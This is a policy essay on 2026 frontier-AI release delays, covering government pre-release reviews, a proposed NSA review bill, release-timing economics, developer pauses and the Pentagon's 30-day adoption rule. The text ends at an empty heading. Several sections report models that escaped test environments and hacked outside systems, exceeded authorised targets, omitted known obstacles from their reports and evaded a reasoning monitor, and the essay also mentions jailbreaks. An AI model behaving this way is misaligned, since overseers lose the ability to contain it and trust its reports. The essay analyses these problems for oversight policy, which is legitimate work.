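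OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to it as a "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who could benefit, including those who defend computer systems. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

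He was right to separate the two. Officials can test a model without deciding which companies may buy it, and a company on the list gains an advantage over competitors left off it. But when a model is good at hacking, the purpose of a limited release is largely to control who uses it first, as Glasswing showed. Anthropic had chosen its own partners in April, and a company that wants to please its customers may not choose better than the government. Anthropic did at least publish the names of its first partners, whereas OpenAI didn't disclose its own. OpenAI also held back Terra and Luna, the cheaper and less capable GPT-5.6 models, along with Sol, the most powerful one.

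| Model | Government action | Who outside the developer had access | Days before wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Licence requirement, June 12 | Nobody | 14, for a list of organisations |
| Fable 5 | Licence requirement, June 12 | Nobody | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request, June 26 | About 20 organisations | 13 |
| A covered model under the June 2 order | Voluntary review | The government | Up to 30, for trusted partners |

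All three delays were shorter than the review the order allows. The suspension was probably the most disruptive, because customers had already begun to use the models and had no warning. By contrast, developers and their customers could plan for a launch around a fixed review window.

### The framework that stayed secret

On August 3, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework for the voluntary review was finished, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials showed it to selected companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it.

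Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. Reviewers would keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

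There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA looks for. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long officials take, how they protect a company's secrets and how a company becomes a trusted partner. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone, but gave little other explanation.

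The companies that have read the rules gain most from this secrecy because they can schedule a release around the review, while a smaller developer may not know whether its next model is covered. Many smaller developers will probably never have models advanced enough to be covered, but they may still want to compete for early access as trusted partners. The government also gains because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it can widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

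In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

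It is unclear whether any model has gone through the full review since. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the administration moved in the opposite direction at the end of September, when it signed an accord under which companies police themselves. The idea of trusted partners survives in at least one arrangement, in which Anthropic and the government now jointly vet the Glasswing members with the freest access to Anthropic's models.

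### Why the irreversible releases are exempt

The framework leaves out open models, even though a review before release is most valuable for them, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The administration had practical reasons. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who advises clients on AI policy at Monument Advocacy, says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models. American supporters of open models also had influential allies. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*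 (2026).

The exemption also means that developers of closed models lose more by going through the review. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released the comparable Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had first spent 30 days in review and Moonshot had still published on the same date, the gap would have been 34 days. This may overstate the loss, since Moonshot might have taken longer if it had needed to learn from the public model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

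### A bill with a deadline for the government

In Congress, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted to make the review mandatory. He announced the American AI Security Act on September 18 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment.

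The NSA would check whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, or with hacking. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the agency would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30. A developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway.

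That last rule prevents the agency from neither approving nor rejecting a model, which is what developers fear most. But it also lets models through unexamined if the agency is short-staffed. This risk is greatest when several developers submit models at once, which could happen because they coordinate their launches or because they work at the same pace. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The bill will work only if the NSA has enough capacity and enough staff with clearances.

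The rule on modified versions could also cause problems. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, so a full 60-day review would have taken up most of the time between the two releases. If a new safeguard counts as a substantial modification, the bill could also delay fixes to a dangerous model. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed regulations, could avoid this by letting developers install urgent safety fixes immediately.

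### What a month of testing can find

A month is plenty of time to run a fixed set of hacking tests. It also gives experts time to look for dangers that the tests don't cover. OpenAI's testers complained in 2025 that they no longer had time for this. CAISI and the NSA can also use classified knowledge of attackers' methods that developers don't have. Thirty days is probably enough to answer questions such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network.

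Testing before release is much less useful for showing that safeguards will hold. The US government helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet within three days of release it had a report of a jailbreak that those testers had apparently missed. More testing would have found more jailbreaks, but Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent them all. Once a model is public, far more people try to get past its safeguards than any agency could employ.

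A model that passes may therefore still have jailbreaks, and their severity matters most. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on added ability, because older models could do the same work. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a scale before June 9, they might have settled the argument in a few days.

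The window also has to leave time for repairs. After Lutnick's first letter, it took 18 days for Anthropic to build its new classifier, CAISI to test it and the government to lift the controls. If reviewers find a similar fault in the first 12 days of a 30-day window, the developer can fix it in time. If they find it in the last week, they have to allow the release or ask for more time, which the executive order doesn't provide. The request to submit models close to release makes this problem worse, though it also means officials test something very close to the finished product.

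Waiting by itself achieves little. If safety work halves the risk from a model every year, 30 days removes only about 5.5% of it. The review is worth the delay mainly if it finds something that changes the decision. Under the June order the NSA can't compel a change, so if it finds a problem, officials can only try to persuade the developer, perhaps by threatening another letter from the Commerce Department. The bill's main advantage over the order is that it would give the NSA's findings legal force.

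### What a month costs

A 30-day delay makes little difference to most users. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so if every model came out a month later, the public would be using models about 1.2 points worse, which few people would notice. Unlike the effect of a one-off delay, though, this gap would be permanent.

Developers lose much more from a delay than their customers do. If a four-month delay halves the commercial gain from a model, a one-month delay loses about 16% of it. The loss would be smaller if every competitor had to wait, but makers of open models don't have to. This helps explain why companies fought over 14, 30 or 90 days when few of their customers would have cared.

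A month's delay could, however, do real harm to some customers, such as a hospital or power company that is under attack and may need the new model to find flaws in its own systems. Giving trusted partners early access reduces this harm for those included. Axios reported that the suspension of Mythos 5 had weakened the cyber defences of American allies, and it was unclear in August whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

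### Rules that set conditions instead of dates

Other laws set requirements for developers but let them choose when to release their models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents, with large fines for those that don't comply. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

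Congress has a similar proposal, the draft Great American AI Act by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. It would also override state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

Under rules like these, the delay can depend on how dangerous the model is. A developer could release a harmless model as soon as it had published the required report, but would have to keep working on a dangerous one until the problem was fixed. A fixed 30-day window can hold up a safe model for weeks, and it ends too soon for a dangerous one that needs 90 days of work.

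The weakness of conditions is that the developer usually decides first whether it has met them. In June, Anthropic believed Fable's safeguards were good enough, and the government disagreed only after the model was on sale. A regulator that acts after release can fine a developer or order changes, which may be enough for mistakes the developer can correct. But if a model could help cause a disaster in its first week, someone independent needs to check the developer's judgement before release.

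The American AI Security Act combines the two approaches by making release depend on the NSA's recommendations and giving the NSA a deadline to produce them. This is better than a 30-day wait alone. It would be better still if the NSA could finish early when a model clearly posed no new danger, and if a missed deadline led to a limited release instead of a general one. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

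### Models already at work inside the company

All of these reviews would begin after the model first becomes dangerous. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its limited release in April. If the company had submitted it for review 30 days before that release, as officials later encouraged developers to do, staff would have used it for nearly two weeks before the review began. In those two weeks, an employee could have misused it or a thief could have stolen the weights. And if the company had kept using the model during the review, the internal-public gap would have grown, which is the drawback that critics of delaying only the public release emphasise.

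Axios reports that the August framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days, but does not specify whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. If they are the developer's, the framework would limit internal use for a month, but only after staff had already used the model for some time, and they could presumably resume using it afterwards.

Lutnick's June letter restricted the use of Fable 5 even within Anthropic, but only for foreign employees. A foreign safety researcher lost access to the model, while the licence requirement allowed an American colleague to keep using it without any new precautions. This may make sense if the danger is espionage, but it does not address the risk of a model taking harmful actions by itself.

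California's law goes further by requiring large developers to consider catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety frameworks and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. But state officials depend on what developers tell them, and a summary may arrive months after a developer's staff began using a model.

Outsiders would need to examine a model when training ends, or even earlier, to catch these dangers in time. Developers have reasons to resist this, since an unfinished model changes from week to week and examining it would expose more of their secrets. The four METR researchers who worked at Anthropic that year nevertheless learned of three models that its staff were using but the public couldn't use. A review tied to release would not have begun for any of these models until Anthropic was ready to sell it.

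## Delays by the developers in autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled an update to its best model, and Google restricted access to a new one. In October Anthropic told investors that it had put off training its next model, and in November its chief executive explained the delay publicly. These decisions are surprising because the companies were competing with one another, and economic theory predicts that companies in a race will release too early.

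### Why rivals release too soon

Suppose two developers are each building a model that improves with every month of work. Customers tend to stay with what they already use, so whoever releases first gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. If both release in the same month, each gets half. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Month of release | Value of the whole market for a model of that quality | Earned by releasing first | Earned by each if both release together |
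|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| 3 | 68 | 48 | 34 |
| 4 | 82 | 57 | 41 |
| 5 | 93 | 65 | 47 |
| 6 | 100 | 70 | 50 |

If a rival has already released, a developer does best by waiting until month 6 to release, which earns it 30% of 100, or 30.

Both developers would be happy to release together in month 6 and earn 50 each. But if one expects the other to wait until then, it can release in month 5 and earn 65. The other, anticipating this, can release in month 4 and earn 57, which is more than it would earn by matching its rival (47) or following it (30). The same reasoning moves the first release forward to month 3 and then to month 2. Neither developer would move it to month 1, because releasing first then earns only 21, while following earns 30. So one developer releases in month 2 and earns 35, and the other follows in month 6 and earns 30. The leader would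 like to wait longer, but then its rival would release first.

More competitors make this worse. With four developers, the three followers would split the 30 evenly, getting 10 each, so releasing in month 1 for 21 becomes attractive.

Economists call this a preemption game. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed one in 1985, and Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies their method to AI in a preliminary paper that has not yet gone through peer review. In Qi's version, a developer that releases at time t earns:

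e^(−rt) × q(t) × s

Here s is the market share, which is again 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. The model's quality is q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), which rises fast at first, then levels off towards 1. The term e^(−rt) makes later income worth less. Each release also causes the public (1 − q)² of harm, so an unfinished model is much more harmful than a nearly finished one.

If γ is 1 and r is 0.1, a developer without rivals would release at time 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91. The best time for society is slightly later, at 2.64. Competition with a rival makes the first release much earlier, at 0.38, when quality is only 0.32 and releasing first is no better for a developer than releasing second.

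Qi's conclusion that both developers release at 0.38 doesn't fit the paper's own numbers. If both released at 0.38 and shared the market, each would earn 0.153, while a developer that let the other release first and followed at 2.40 would earn 0.215. One should therefore lead and the other follow, as in the example above, though the first release still comes far too early.

Qi then compares four remedies. The last column is the models' value to their users minus the harm, assuming both developers release at the time shown.

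| Remedy | Time of release | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Compulsory waiting period of about 0.19 | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Promises to wait that developers can't break | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum standard of quality | 2.64 | 0.705 |

If one developer leads and the other follows, the result without any remedy is close to zero instead of −0.587, but this is still much worse than the results in the bottom two rows. Those two results are almost equal, so nearly all of the loss in this example comes from the race. Even a developer that cared nothing about safety would wait until 2.40 if it had no rival.

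That conclusion depends on Qi's assumption that a better model is also a safer one. The assumption is reasonable when the danger comes from a model's mistakes, but not when it comes from the model's skill at hacking. In the second case, a developer that waits for higher quality might release a more harmful model.

The claim that a compulsory wait backfires is also doubtful. Qi assumes that a developer must stop improving its model when the wait begins, and argues that it will therefore submit a worse model earlier to keep the same release date. But the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's earnings by the same proportion, so neither has a new reason to hurry. Under Qi's own payoffs, the public would get the same model a little later. Qi does accept that a wait helps if the developer can keep working on the model during it.

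Tan's economics paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that fear of disaster may not slow the race. If a catastrophe would hurt both developers whoever caused it, each would suffer the same harm whether it led or followed, so that harm doesn't affect its choice between the two. Another economics paper, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), points out that companies may also release too late, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience.

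A promise to wait is the remedy most relevant to the decisions of autumn 2026. In Qi's model, such a promise works only if others can see whether the developer is keeping it and the developer suffers for breaking it. Otherwise everyone ignores it and the race continues. Qi's example of a failed promise is Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. The company dropped it in February 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

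### What OpenAI and Google held back

The autumn's delays followed a summer in which several developers' models escaped from test environments and, in some cases, hacked into outside systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers over the following days, but it restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group. Customers who didn't need those functions could therefore use the model without waiting for OpenAI to decide who could be trusted with them.

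OpenAI had also written a new test after the summer's incidents, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Yet on September 28, less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a very similar fault. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company thought the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Either the new version had got worse or the test had missed something, and in both cases OpenAI was right not to rely on the earlier model's perfect score.

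OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That condition was clear, and someone inside the company could check it quickly. The condition for releasing a new Astra was vaguer. The model had to be better at following its instructions and reporting on its work, and OpenAI decided when it was good enough.

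GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 50 days after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. The company published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, on the same day. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from it that make the delay look only partly successful:

- On most tests of whether it behaves as intended, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.
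- It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.
- It had become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted which dangerous requests it refuses.
- In some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

GPT-6.2 was worse at reporting obstacles than GPT-6, the model customers already had. This is the most awkward finding, because poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be better at reporting than GPT-6.1, which was not part of the comparison. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI had released to outsiders with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

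Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and limited access at first, as OpenAI had with GPT-5.6 in June. This gave Google time to watch a few customers use the model. A developer can easily reverse a limited release, or widen it as soon as a competitor becomes threatening.

### What Anthropic postponed

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for other developers.

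Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic had already done. The company had postponed three things, and several news reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six-week delay was to a model's public release. But the Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, reports that Amodei moved the model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei's post on X, reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), also refers to pretraining.

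Anthropic has delayed the general release of some new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. It also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

| What the company held back | Condition for going ahead | Who judges | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Better at keeping to its instructions and reporting its work | OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, after 50 days |
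| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Enough progress on safety and security by January | Anthropic | Still waiting |
| General release of some Anthropic models | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, but others are still waiting |
| Full internal use of one Anthropic model | More testing and stronger controls | Anthropic | Amodei describes the limits in the past tense, so they may be over |

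Delaying pretraining is the most unusual of these steps, because it comes before there is a model to release, misuse or steal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, so it makes sense to protect them first. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is building new computing systems for this purpose.

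Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic has also reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and plans to move more than 100 others. These reassignments may matter more than the six-week delay itself. If safety work halves a risk every year, six weeks of it removes only about 8%, but a larger team could remove more and would still be there after the delay ended.

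The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had objected that delaying only public deployment leaves the public further and further behind what a developer uses internally. Postponing pretraining avoids this problem because staff don't get the new model either. Limiting internal use of a finished model also helps. But holding back general releases widens the gap unless Anthropic's staff also have to stop using the withheld models.

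The later dates also have to move. If Anthropic starts pretraining six weeks late but keeps its original release date, it will have to cut six weeks from the rest of the schedule, and testing of the finished model is the easiest part to shorten.

### Fourteen days now, and perhaps 90 by law

Anthropic also announced that after it trains a future model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

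He suggests that the law should eventually require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model needs help from the one before it, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 successive generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

A 14-day wait would therefore hardly slow Anthropic at its present pace. METR found three unreleased models in use there. The first finished training in July and the last in September or October, so Anthropic was finishing a new one every month or two. If all three advanced the frontier, a 90-day wait would have been a serious constraint, because at least one newer model would have finished training before researchers could use the first to build successors. A 14-day wait would matter only if AI sped up the work so much that a new generation could arrive every week or two.

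Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks that even the longer waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that four generations a year could still bring enormous changes if each were a large step, because a wait limits how often models can improve one another but not how large each improvement is.

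A large exemption also lets Anthropic use the new model at once for work on safety, alignment and security, according to the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, and the company itself decides what belongs in those categories. Some work will be hard to classify. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code makes a model both safer and more capable. The exemption is still worth having, because without it Anthropic could not use its best model to help examine that same model.

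Besides a speed limit, Amodei's principles for Congress cover risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies, and a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies may spend on AI research instead, but prefers the power to block because it rewards developers for making models safer. A company under a fixed computing limit would gain nothing by improving its safeguards.

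Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that this can work. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approving models one at a time could give companies official endorsement while they continued to act dangerously. This objection also applies to Anthropic's conditions. Engineers can measure whether a misuse classifier blocks a known attack, but they have no comparable way to measure alignment, which is half of what Anthropic says it must improve before January.

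Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. By November Amodei was arguing that federal law should be a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but its lobbying over the next year will be much better evidence of this than the essay.

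Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI's 50-day delay could in theory have hurt the company, since a lead at the frontier typically lasts about seven weeks. During the delay, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered lasting damage. It said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra while they waited, so they missed only the improvements in the new version.

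The effect of Anthropic's delay is harder to estimate because the model doesn't exist yet. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Chinese developers keep going at the same speed, the delay would give up between 12% and 23% of that lead. The public loses much less, since six weeks of progress at the recent rate adds about 1.6 points to Epoch AI's index.

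Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out, and Anthropic had disclosed the delay before it listed on the stock market on November 19. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, it said it had recently postponed pretraining "for more than a month".

The preemption game suggests that a developer acting alone mostly loses customers to its rivals. Amodei believes that there is also a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, and this pushes its rivals to adopt the same practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, which is some evidence for this effect. But letting in evaluators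 is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than stopping work for six weeks, and no rival has yet announced a matching delay to its training.

On November 30, OpenAI published its own statement, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking other developers to promise the same. The statement had no threshold, timetable or enforcer. In Qi's model, rivals would ignore such a promise.

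### Checking a delay from outside

Customers can see that OpenAI hasn't released GPT-6.1 Astra, but people outside Anthropic can't easily verify that a training run hasn't started. The blog Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original November date either, so Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for both the plan and the change. It still concludes that the plan changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

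I would expect embedded evaluators to be the best way to close this gap.

 

Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". Someone with that access could use the schedule and computing records to confirm that pretraining hadn't begun. They could also check which projects used a new model during its first 14 days.

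Zvi praises the commitment but reports that developers haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also need permission to publish what they find, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report in November. If the results stay inside the company, a rival deciding whether to wait would learn little from them.

Anthropic could make its dates easier to check with very little effort. It already publishes cryptographic hashes of software flaws before revealing the details, and it could do the same with the planned start date of each training run. Outsiders could later confirm that the planned date hadn't been changed, but they would still need an evaluator to confirm that the run hadn't started early.

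The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed on September 29, could extend such checks to the whole industry. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Its milestones fall in December, shortly before Anthropic has to decide whether to begin pretraining. If the auditors have started by then, that decision would be a good first test for them.

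Auditors can check whether a classifier blocks 99% of a set of attacks, or whether the new systems for protecting weights are running, but not whether Anthropic's management ought to feel satisfied. The company would therefore have to write down definite conditions before January. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke its word would face embarrassment but no penalty under it. For now, the strongest outside pressure on Anthropic to tell the truth about its delay probably comes from securities law, which protects its shareholders rather than the people its models might harm.

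## The Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models

While developers were deciding which models to hold back, the US military was trying to get new ones sooner. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to make the latest AI models available internally within 30 days of their public release. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has more than three million staff and contractors. Some use AI for paperwork and others to identify potential targets.

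### What Hegseth ordered

In the Department of War's (2026) memorandum to its senior leaders, Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made deployment within 30 days a primary criterion for buying models in future.

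The rule requires the CDAO to make deployment within 30 days possible, but it doesn't require anyone to install every new model. The 30 days start at public release, so time in limited release doesn't count. Hegseth set no penalty for missing the deadline, though a slow supplier could lose its next contract. He also made no exception for dangerous uses, so the same deadline applies to a model that drafts supply requests and one that helps plan strikes.

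Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) calls the 30-day deadline striking. Much of the rest of the strategy was familiar, since it was the department's third AI strategy in about four years and the department had already been asking for systems with replaceable parts.

### Who has to clear a model

Before staff can use a model on a military network, an official must grant an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the security risks. According to a former defence official in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment the model runs in, while the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

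These checks are mostly about security. A model can pass them and still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher in a satellite image. Testers need to watch operators use the model on realistic work to find such errors.

Certification has also been slow. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). OpenAI made general releases in July, September and November 2026. At that pace, a newly certified model would be five to eight releases out of date.

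Hegseth told the department to eliminate "blockers" in areas including authorisations, testing and certification. He ordered Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wanted each part of the department to accept authorisations granted by another. Sharing authorisations is sensible because it saves time without removing a test. Waivers are riskier because they can remove tests, and a board set up to remove barriers is badly placed to decide which ones to keep.

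In June, President Trump issued a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they could adopt advanced models quickly, Crowell & Moring reports. Small Wars Journal objects that Trump's plan assumes speed and safety can proceed together, when historically they have traded off against each other.

If the NSA's findings from the voluntary 30-day review before release also counted towards military clearance, the department would have about 60 days for its checks and could still meet Hegseth's deadline.

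### Is being months behind dangerous?

Hegseth argued that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that American forces must update their systems faster than an enemy can adapt. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no evidence for this comparison, and which risk is greater surely depends on what the model is used for.

He has a good case against the old practice. The best open-weight models come out about four months behind the closed ones. If an enemy installed them on the day of release, American forces using models more than four months old would lose the benefit of American developers' lead. A certification process lasting a year or more could therefore be a military weakness.

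But the same reasoning doesn't support a 30-day limit. A force that took 60 or 90 days would still have newer technology than that enemy, which would also need time to test and install its models. A shorter limit makes the most sense for defending computer networks, where a new model may find flaws that attackers are about to find too.

As an example of success, the department told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had produced a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. A much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Most of that gain probably came from having a usable model at all, rather than a brand-new one.

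### When the model changes before the tests are finished

Suppose the department had followed the 30-day schedule for OpenAI's models and begun a 90-day evaluation of each on its release date:

| Model | Release began | In military use | Evaluation finished | Replaced by the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | August 8 | October 7 | October 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | October 3 | December 2 | December 17 |

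The results for GPT-5.6 would have arrived four days after the department stopped using it, and those for GPT-6 Astra would have been useful for 15 days.

Rare mistakes are especially hard to measure in the time available. To be 95% sure that a model makes a serious mistake on less than one in 1,000 images, testers need to see it handle about 3,000 images without a serious mistake. If people check 50 answers a day, this takes 60 days, and they have to repeat it for the next model. The department could save most of that work by keeping images whose correct answers it already knows and running every new model on them automatically. This wouldn't help much with a battle plan, which has no single correct answer.

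A newer model can also be worse in important ways. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was worse at reporting obstacles in its work. Military staff often use AI to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors, and a commander who reads only the brief may not notice that something is missing. Researchers at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the National Defense University, argue that AI is becoming part of how armed forces acquire, filter and act on knowledge. If they are right, changing models can change what a commander believes about the battlefield.

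Operators also have to learn the new model's faults. A model might misidentify 4% of vehicles, but analysts who know its typical errors catch three quarters of them, leaving 1% of vehicles misidentified. Its replacement misidentifies only 2%, but the analysts at first catch just a quarter of those errors, leaving 1.5%. The new model becomes safer than the old one once they catch more than half. If another replacement arrives before then, they may never reach that point, even though each model is more accurate than the last.

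Hegseth's measures of success don't deal with this directly, and he didn't ask for a maximum error rate. He asked the CDAO to track how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. He also wanted benchmarks within 90 days for whether a model is objective, a deadline that one critic, Dalton, calls unrealistic in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

For office work, 30 days seems reasonable because a person can correct a bad draft. In targeting, a strike on the wrong building can't be undone, even if the department has saved a copy of the old model and can switch back to it in minutes. The department should therefore keep the old model in service for targeting until the new one has done at least as well on the same cases.

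### How long updates have taken

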